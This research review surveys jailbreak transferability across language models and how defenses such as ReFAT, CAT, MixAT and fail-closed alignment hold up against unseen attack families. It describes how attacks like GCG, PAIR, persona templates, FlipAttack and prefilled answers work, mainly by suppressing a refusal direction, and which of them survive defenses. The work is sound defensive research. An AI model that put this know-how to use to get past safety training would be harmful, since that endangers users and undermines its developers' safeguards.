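The final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* adds a comparison of attack families, in which persona-style jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than ciphers. The paper suggests that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. If that is right, the two families exploit different weaknesses.

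Ciphers may also transfer less because the second model can't read them. In one of Angell's examples, a request for help taking over someone's computer had its vowels removed, and the model explained an ordinary remote-login tool instead. Another possible reason is that ciphers work less often on every model. A fair comparison would use only ciphers that both models can read, and would compare how often each attack transfers with how often it usually succeeds on the target.

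Personas don't always transfer either. The amoral-advisor persona was very effective on only three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen2.5-7B and the Gemma 2 models. Angell also doubted that all attacks work the same way. In the talk, Angell suggested that GCG suffixes may work by interfering with the refusal direction, but was unsure whether the same mechanism explains why personas transfer.

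### Models trained on the same data

The 20 models in that study differ in size, architecture, data and safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, removes most of these differences. The researchers started from 25 data recipes, or ways of selecting and filtering pretraining text. Each recipe had three pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, to produce 150 one-billion-parameter models.

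They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared the models' vulnerability profiles. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the researchers corrected for sampling noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the measured correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and each $\rho$ estimates the correlation between a model's profile and a second profile of the same model made from 20 new answers. In the table, a prompt "reliably" breaks a model if the model refuses it at most one time in ten. The third column covers the 10% of prompts that work best on one model. It gives their success rate on the other model divided by their success rate on the first.

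| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Relative success of the strongest tenth | Prompts that reliably break one model and also reliably break the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that which jailbreaks work on a model depends far more on its pretraining run than on its data. The table supports this, but it also shows that the models have much in common. Suppose each profile is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all 150 models, one from the data recipe, one from the pretraining run, and one from the order of the safety examples. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common. Under these simplified assumptions, 78% of the variance comes from the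 part common to all the models, 3% from the recipe, 17% from the run, and 2% from the order of the safety examples.

The common part is probably smaller for models from different developers, because these 150 models also share an architecture, a size and a set of safety data. The 2% also underestimates what safety training contributes, since only the order of the examples changed. But the effect of the pretraining run doesn't seem to depend on one safety dataset. When the researchers replaced the safety data for three of the base models, the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178.

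Judging errors may also have inflated the common part, because the judge often misses refusals in answers to jailbreak prompts. It counted models as failing to refuse 52.8% of the time on average, but correcting against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. On four models with human labels, those from the same run still correlated more closely than those from different runs, by 0.156.

### Training the same model again

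The part specific to a run is accidental, and even repeating the training doesn't reproduce it. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with the same seed, data and code. The runs still differed because graphics processors don't always do calculations in the same order, which slightly changes the rounding errors. The weights differed by a few parts per million after one step, and by the end they were about 94% as far apart as those of two runs with different seeds.

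After safety training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models from a single run. Repeating the seed therefore preserved little of what makes a run's weaknesses distinctive.

Those weaknesses are distinctive enough to identify a run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for its closest match among a second set of models, also one from each run. They found the right run every time using all the prompts, and 98% of the time using a random set of 50. They could identify the data recipe of an unfamiliar run for only 24 of 50 models, even with nearly all the prompts.

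*One Leak Away* (2025) used probes on a model's activations to predict whether a jailbreak would transfer to fine-tuned versions of that model. For versions of Llama-2-7B-chat that were not used to train the probes, accuracy was about 75% or higher from the middle layers on. Llama-2-7B-chat had already been through safety training, so the weaknesses that its fine-tuned versions inherit need not come from pretraining.

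### Strong templates and unusual pairings

The best attack on one model is often not the best on another. Chang and colleagues' set included 1,212 prompts that each put one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 handwritten templates. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

This understates how well jailbreaks transfer. With 91 templates, two models would have the same top template by chance only about 1% of the time, and several templates may be nearly tied for the top. Each success rate also comes from just 5 to 24 prompts, which helps explain why even models from the same run had different top templates a third of the time. Large differences between templates carried over better. If one template beat another by more than 20 percentage points on one model, the order was reversed on a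 model from a different run only 8.9% of the time. Leads of 10 to 20 points were reversed 25.3% of the time.

Two models can also agree simply because some templates are stronger and some requests are easier. To remove this agreement, the researchers fitted each model's non-refusal rates with

$$v_{tq} = \mu + a_t + b_q + e_{tq}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average, $a_t$ is the strength of template $t$, and $b_q$ is how easily the model gives in to request $q$. The remainder $e_{tq}$ is high if a template works unusually well on one particular request.

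On these prompts, the correlation between models from the same run was originally 0.210 higher than between models from different runs. When the researchers compared only the remainders, the gap grew to 0.525. A corrected correlation can't be much above 1, so the correlation between remainders from different runs can be at most about 0.48. Models from different runs are therefore similar mostly in which templates are strong and which requests are easy, and much less in which template works for which request.

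This makes the results of Chang and colleagues easier to reconcile with those of Angell and colleagues, who argue that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share rather than quirks of individual models. The strongest prompts in Chang's study work on nearly every model, and a set of 33 very different strategies will mostly show such large differences in strength. The quirks appear when researchers test individual prompts on otherwise similar models.

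Researchers could test Angell's measure of similarity on the 150 models, which all have the same architecture and safety data. If models with more similar representations also had more similar weaknesses, differences in model family could not explain it.

It is unclear how large the run-specific part is in bigger models. On one data recipe, the gap between models from the same run and from different runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These results are not enough to show a trend, and pretraining much larger models repeatedly is very expensive.

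### Why prompts transfer and changes to activations do not

An attacker can copy a prompt from one model to another, but a vector that jailbreaks one model by changing its activations usually does nothing to another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this with two networks that behave identically but use different coordinates inside. The first turns an input $x$ into activations $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and reads them with $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The outputs are the same:

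$$(Q^{\top}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Any change to the input therefore affects both networks equally, but adding a vector $\delta$ to the activations changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best possible $\delta$ for the first network has an effect on the second that is, on average, about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large in size. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3-8B, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction.

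Their experiments fit this explanation. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Noise added to the image fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one it was designed for, or slightly less often. Noise added to the inner layers mostly failed to transfer. For language models, they trained 80 vectors that go before the request in place of ordinary tokens. These vectors could jailbreak the model they were trained on, but rarely affected other models with activations of the same size.

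The same reasoning may explain why earlier studies could not transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a newer version of the study, a doctored image acts like a change to a model's activations, because each model converts images into activations in its own way. Such changes can still transfer between models whose internal geometry is similar enough.

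The proof applies only to networks with identical behavior, and real models refuse different prompts. It explains why text jailbreaks can transfer, but not how often they do. When Gupta and colleagues optimized text suffixes against pairs of vision-language models, the same suffix could work 0% of the time on one model outside the pair and 100% on another. Suffixes tended to transfer better to models built on the same language model.

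Two models can refuse in the same way even if a steering vector from one has no effect on the other, since separately trained models have no common set of axes. Chang and colleagues found that refusal directions from different runs on the same data were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of −0.02, compared with 0.95 within a run. Within one model, however, a refusal direction works across languages.

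### Copying one model's refusal signal into another

Chang and colleagues compared two models' refusal signals without comparing their refusal directions. For each prompt, they measured how far model $O$'s activation lay along $O$'s refusal direction, relative to $O$'s average and spread. They then edited a second model, $M$, to have the same relative value for that prompt along $M$'s refusal direction. If the two models break on different prompts because those prompts lower their refusal signals by different amounts, the edited model $M'$ should start to break on the same prompts as $O$.

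They measured how much of the gap this closed:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, M_{\text{twin}}) - r(M, O)}$$

Here $r$ is the corrected correlation between two profiles, and $M_{\text{twin}}$ comes from the same pretraining run as $M$. Across three pairs of models, the edit raised the correlation with $O$ from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90, compared with 0.98 for twins. The closure was 0.48, so the refusal signal accounts for about half of the difference between runs. When the researchers assigned $O$'s values to the wrong prompts, the edit made the two profiles less alike (closure −1.23).

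This suggests that the refusal signal has the same function in each model, while chance differences in training affect which prompts weaken it. But the experiment covers only one-billion-parameter models from a single data recipe. The researchers also made the edit in a late layer and at every token of the answer, where the signal may partly reflect a decision already made. To check for this, they estimated the model's output from the same layer. Controlling for that estimate only slightly weakened the link between differences in the refusal signal and differences in vulnerability, from 0.575 to 0.528.

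Research on optimized suffixes supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) found that three measurements correlate strongly with whether a suffix transfers: how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix, how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction, and how much it shifts them in perpendicular directions. The correlation with perpendicular shifts suggests that transfer also depends on something other than the refusal signal, which would fit with Chang and colleagues' edit closing only half of the gap.

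## Whether a defense against one technique protects against the others

Testing defenses is a more direct way to find out what attacks on a single model have in common. Researchers train a model to resist some attacks, then measure how well it resists attacks that were left out of the training. If the attacks share a weakness, training against some should also protect against the others.

The result means little without a measure of over-refusal. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as one of the comparison methods in *AttentionSwitch*, using 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless ones paired with normal answers. The model then refused 98.7% of harmful prompts across nine test sets, but it also refused 98.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous and gave a helpful answer to only 4.4% of ordinary requests.

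A fair test also has to compare the defense with ordinary refusal training, because training a model to refuse plain harmful requests may help against every attack. And researchers have to rerun search-based attacks such as GCG and PAIR on the defended model, since prompts written for the original model may fail on any altered version.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Yu and colleagues based their defense, ReFAT, on their claim that attacks work by lowering one refusal signal. Every four training steps, they recompute the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training keeps changing the model's activations. They remove this direction at every layer while the model processes some of the harmful requests, and train the model to refuse them anyway. On harmless requests, they leave the activations alone and train the model to answer. The training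 data contains no jailbreaks, so every attack in the test is held out.

The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data, using attack success rates (ASRs) averaged over three judges. "Direction removed" means the researchers set the refusal direction to its level for harmless requests. The last column is the share of 100 harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten templates | Direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
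|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27% | 30% | 2% | 7% | 53% | 97% |
| Refusal training | 28% | 29% | 1% | 7% | 51% | 96% |
| ReFAT | 13% | 12% | 1% | 6% | 10% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 64% | 70% | 77% | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 43% | 50% | 15% | 70% | 88% |
| ReFAT | 17% | 22% | 29% | 7% | 21% | 88% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61% | 38% | 13% | 26% | 93% | 89% |
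| Refusal training | 55% | 30% | 12% | 10% | 44% | 88% |
| ReFAT | 12% | 9% | 7% | 10% | 19% | 89% |

ReFAT lowered the success of all four text attacks on all three models and caused almost no extra over-refusal. This is good evidence that the attacks share a step, because ReFAT differs from ordinary refusal training only in removing one direction.

But the part of the training that helped most depended on the attack. Ordinary refusal training barely helped against GCG, where most of the improvement came from removing the direction. Against handwritten templates, ordinary refusal training produced most of the improvement on Mistral-7B and all of it on Gemma-7B. Many of those templates may have worked only because the models had received too little refusal training.

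After ReFAT, removing the refusal direction was no longer the most effective attack on two of the models. AutoDAN succeeded 29% of the time on Mistral-7B, compared with 21% for removing the direction, and GCG did slightly better than removing it on Llama-3-8B. The attacks that still work therefore probably do something besides suppressing the refusal direction.

In two published examples of the remaining failures on Llama-3-8B, a GCG suffix made the model answer in Italian or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied language. However, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that a direction taken from English text also controls refusal in other languages, so the model may instead need training to refuse in those styles.

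ReFAT also made a willing opening less likely to lead to a harmful answer. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the trained Llama model, it still began with a friendly sentence, but then declined or explained why the request was harmful.

### Training on plain harmful requests alone

The AttentionSwitch defense itself needs even less training data than ReFAT. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the outputs of 20% of its attention heads. For each selected head and each token of the prompt, it multiplies the head's output by

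$$m = \exp\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{q \cdot w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

where $q$ is the head's query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens it attends to, scaled to a standard size. The method learns $w$ and $b$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in $q$. The multiplier can range from one fifth to five, so the defense can quiet a head or amplify it. It also learns which heads to select.

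Obidov and colleagues trained separate versions, each on 15 harmful prompts of a single kind plus 15 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of test prompts that the models rejected, averaged over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The last column shows over-refusal on 250 harmless XSTest requests.

| Harmful training prompts | Handwritten jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
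|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 11.1% |
| GCG | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 11.4% |

Over all nine test sets, training on just 15 plain requests raised the average rejection rate from 71.2% to 96.4%. Training on a mixture of 15 plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG prompts raised it to 96.6%, so examples of jailbreaks were hardly necessary. Fifteen requests are too few to teach a model much about what is harmful. The defense probably strengthens a response to harm that the model already has, which can work only if the attacks leave enough of that response in place.

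The results still show a small difference between families. Compared with plain requests, GCG examples improved rejection of GCG prompts by 2.5 percentage points but did not help against handwritten jailbreaks or PAIR. Handwritten examples improved protection against all three.

The nine test sets behind the 96.4% average cover a fairly narrow range of attacks. One set consists of plain harmful requests, and six come from GCG and related methods that optimize strings of tokens. None of the nine uses ciphers, translation, prefilled answers or many-turn conversations, which are the attacks most likely to behave differently from those tested.

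The main test also seems to use prompts written for the undefended models. When Obidov and colleagues reran GCG and PAIR against the defended models, they rejected an average of 85.2% of the prompts, compared with 59.2% without the defense. Llama-3.1-8B rejected at least 98% of the ready-made PAIR prompts, but only 78% of those written against the defense. It had rejected 71% with no defense, so much of the apparent protection against PAIR on that model disappeared when the attack was adapted to the defense.

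### Training on one attack family

Protection carries over less well when researchers change the model's weights to resist one family of attacks. *MixAT* (2025) compares several such defenses on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. One trains the model on GCG suffixes, and another on persuasive rewrites from the PAP attack. A third, continuous adversarial training (CAT), alters the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens when they enter the model. At each training step, CAT searches for small changes to these vectors that make a harmful answer more likely and trains the model to refuse despite them. The paper's own method, also called MixAT, combines the persuasive rewrites with CAT's changes to embeddings.

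| Training | Persuasion | PAIR | Handwritten templates | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG suffixes | 65% | 7.5% | 45% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 2.5% | 15% | 57.5% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 5% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |

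The "at least one attack" column counts requests that the model answered under any attack in the study, including attacks not listed here. By this measure, training on GCG suffixes and training on persuasive rewrites were equally weak defenses, although each almost completely stopped the attack it was trained on.

The model trained on GCG suffixes seems to resist PAIR very well, but it also refused about two thirds of the harmless XSTest requests. The model trained on persuasive rewrites is more useful evidence because it remained almost as willing to answer harmless requests as before. Its training carried over well to PAIR, which also rewrites the request in natural language, but much less well to GCG, as one would expect if persuasion and PAIR exploit a shared weakness that GCG mostly does not rely on. The gap between 15% and 55% is too large to be due to chance, even though the test seems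 to have used only 40 requests.

Yu and colleagues tested the same kind of GCG training on a model that stayed more helpful. On Mistral-7B, the training cut GCG's success from 64% to 23% and PAIR's from 70% to 40%, while the model still answered 80% of harmless XSTest requests. But ordinary refusal training had already brought PAIR down to 43%, so the GCG examples added strong protection against GCG and almost none against PAIR. On Llama-3-8B, they lowered PAIR's success by about ten points more than refusal training did, so some protection carried over.

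The choice of training attacks also matters for defenses that learn to reason about a prompt. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained such a defense on two or three of five attacks. Training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, both of which hide the request inside another task, carried over especially well to unfamiliar attacks. Training on PAIR and FlipAttack, which scrambles the request, carried over less well. This is more consistent with attacks exploiting different combinations of a limited number of weaknesses than with all attacks exploiting the same weakness or each exploiting a separate one.

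### Defenses that stop GCG but not PAIR

CAT uses no examples of jailbreak prompts, so one might expect it to protect against attacks in general. Coalson and Hong compared it with other defenses on five models, rerunning GCG and PAIR on each defended version. The table gives results before and after CAT.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58% → 19.5% | 11% → 31% | 72% → 20% |
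| Llama-3-8B | 17.5% → 1% | 18.5% → 15.5% | 98% → 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.5% → 2% | 31% → 15.5% | 98% → 64% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40% → 6.5% | 32% → 23% | 100% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% → 1% | 27% → 3.5% | 94% → 58% |

CAT reduced GCG's success by at least two thirds on every model, but its effect on PAIR varied. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR became almost three times as successful, even though the model now refused 80% of harmless XSTest requests. Over-refusal would lower PAIR's success rate, so it cannot explain this result. CAT may have made the model more sensitive to dangerous-sounding words, which PAIR can avoid, without making it better at detecting a harmful aim.

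PAIR's success rose on only one of the five models, and on Qwen2.5-14B CAT stopped most PAIR attacks. But in the *MixAT* tests, there was a similar gap on Llama-3-8B, where CAT cut GCG's success from 47.5% to 7.5% while PAIR's went from 67.5% to 70%. These results are good evidence that some models have a weakness to PAIR that protection against GCG does not remove.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer separation in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They gave the start of a harmful answer to a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, and had it write prompts that could plausibly have come before that answer. They then used these prompts both as an attack and as training data, with different harmful requests for training and testing.

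The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. "Random changes" is the Best-of-N attack, which keeps altering the request's characters until the model answers.

| Training | Random changes | Generated natural prompts | GCG | PAIR | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 39% | 30% | 66% |
| CAT | 0% | 88% | 4% | 13% | 46% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 54% |
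| Generated prompts and CAT | 0% | 32% | 8% | 8% | 46% |

CAT completely stopped the random changes but barely affected the natural prompts. Training on natural prompts did the reverse. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, a defense that nearly eliminated one should have substantially weakened the other. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the two defended models answered similar shares of harmless requests.

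Hu and colleagues attribute the result to how few prompts CAT trains on. It thoroughly tests small changes to each one, but the prompts cover little of natural language. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of generated prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 lowered the natural-prompt attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The researchers also tested four defenses on Llama-3-8B, including CAT. These held GCG's success rate to 9% or less and PAIR's to 15% or less, but the natural prompts succeeded 77% to 94% of the time.

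The natural prompts only have to lead to the harmful answer. They don't have to preserve the wording or even the full meaning of the original request, so some may look fairly innocent. The model would then be failing to recognize the harm rather than failing to refuse, and the defense in *HARC* also helped least with that kind of failure. The separation between the two attacks would still be real, but part of it would come from the difficulty of judging a prompt's purpose.

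### Building several refusal directions

Coalson and Hong also tested their own defense, which they call fail-closed alignment. They argue that current models are "fail-open", meaning that refusal involves several directions but suppressing one is often enough to make the model comply. They therefore train the model to refuse in several independent ways, so that an attack has to disable all of them.

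Training proceeds in ten rounds, each with these steps:

1. They search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. They add it to the directions found in earlier rounds and remove all of these from the activations, at every layer and token.
3. With the directions removed, they train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. This forces it to find another way of refusing.
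4. They also train it to answer 4,700 harmless requests as the original model did, without removing anything.

To remove several directions at once, they compute a set of perpendicular vectors of length one that spans them. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $Q$, the operation is

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

This method extends ordinary ablation to more than one direction. Unlike ReFAT, it prevents the model from returning to a direction it used in an earlier round.

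To test whether the trained model has several ways of refusing, Coalson and Hong removed the ten directions one after another from Llama-3-8B. After they had removed all ten, harmful requests still succeeded only 1% of the time. In a version trained by removing only the newest direction in each round, success rose to 97% as they removed the directions. Adding a single direction to harmless requests also caused refusals, and three of the ten directions each made the model refuse more than 90% of the time.

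However, the last five directions were almost inactive on harmful prompts. The researchers suspect that in later rounds the model learned to refuse in non-linear ways that a search for directions misses. The method therefore seems to create backup mechanisms, but not necessarily ten, and not all of them are directions.

### What attacks do to the new directions

The attacks that had weakened the original refusal direction also weakened the new ones, but by different amounts. In the trained Llama-3-8B, GCG weakened each of the first five directions by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%.

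These measurements support both a shared weakness and separate ones. Every attack weakened all five directions, so the attacks have something in common. But the proportions differed from attack to attack, which measuring a single refusal direction could not have revealed. The training had changed how the model refuses, so these differences may not have existed in the original model.

The average success rate across the five models and six attacks fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. Coalson and Hong used no jailbreaks in training, but they chose the final version of each model partly by its resistance to five of the six attacks, tested on separate requests. GCG was the only attack used in neither training nor selection, and its success rate fell to 3% or less on every model.

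Over-refusal increased moderately. On average, the models answered 80% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 92%, based on 50 requests per model. The researchers' own average, 88.5%, is higher because it also includes ordinary instructions, which the models nearly always answered. Latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to activations inside the model, reached a similar average ASR of 2.1%, but the models then answered only 61% of the XSTest requests. Separate refusal directions may therefore do more to limit over-refusal than to improve robustness.

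FlipAttack still worked 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, down from 82%, while no other attack worked more than 3% of the time. An experiment with a different defense suggests that FlipAttack does not exploit a separate weakness, although this result alone could mean that it does.

That defense trains a model to recover with a refusal after a harmful opening, and it did nothing to reduce FlipAttack's 82% success rate on Gemma-2-9B. Coalson and Hong found that FlipAttack weakened the refusal direction by 96.4% in the resulting model. Restoring the direction stopped the attack completely, but the attack still succeeded 80% of the time when they added a random vector of the same size instead. A defense can therefore fail against an attack that works through the familiar refusal direction, so its failure doesn't by itself show that the attack uses a different internal step.

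Prefilled answers are harder to reconcile with a single weakness. Coalson and Hong wrote the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer and let each defended model continue. This worked at most 5.5% of the time on both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama-3-8B it worked 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, although the six text attacks succeeded on that model only 0.5% of the time on average. Having several backup ways to refuse a prompt evidently did little to help the model stop once an answer had begun. This agrees with Kwon's finding that prefilling works largely because language models tend to continue text consistently.

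### Preparing for unseen attacks

Some researchers try to prepare a model for unfamiliar attacks by simulating their effects. *Steering Beyond the Support* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) does this without using any jailbreak prompts. It starts with the activations of harmful requests that a model refuses and searches for a variety of changes that push those activations out of the refusing state. It then trains a steering mechanism to push them back while leaving the activations of harmless requests unchanged. Repeating the two steps produces harder simulated attacks and a stronger defense.

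Most attack success rates fell below 5% across three models and six well-known jailbreak families. During training, the simulated activations covered more and more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy. This suggests that jailbreaks with very different wording lead to a limited range of internal states, which researchers can find without knowing the attacks. But the method searches for many different changes, so its success is consistent with either one shared weakness or several.

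Another approach is to let an attacking model invent new strategies while the defending model learns to resist them. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o extract ideas from published jailbreak research. The attacker, which started from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, used these ideas to write single-turn prompts. It learned from its failures, and the defender trained on the successful attacks.

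After the first round, the attacker broke the initial defender 73% of the time, although that model already had a strong defense. The same attacks worked 57% of the time on a model with a different defense, so the two defenses had left similar gaps. The defender eventually reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%. This suggests that learning from some strategies helps against later ones, but the 7% measures resistance to an attacker the defender had trained with, and that resistance may not extend to other attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of layered safeguards, a guard model that stopped nearly every attack from a genetic search let through far more from a rewriting attack.

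An attacker's knowledge of the defense can matter as much as the style of the attack. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested a defense based on internal representations that had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. When attackers knew how the defense worked, 46% of attacks succeeded on average. A replacement defense limited such attackers to a 7% success rate.
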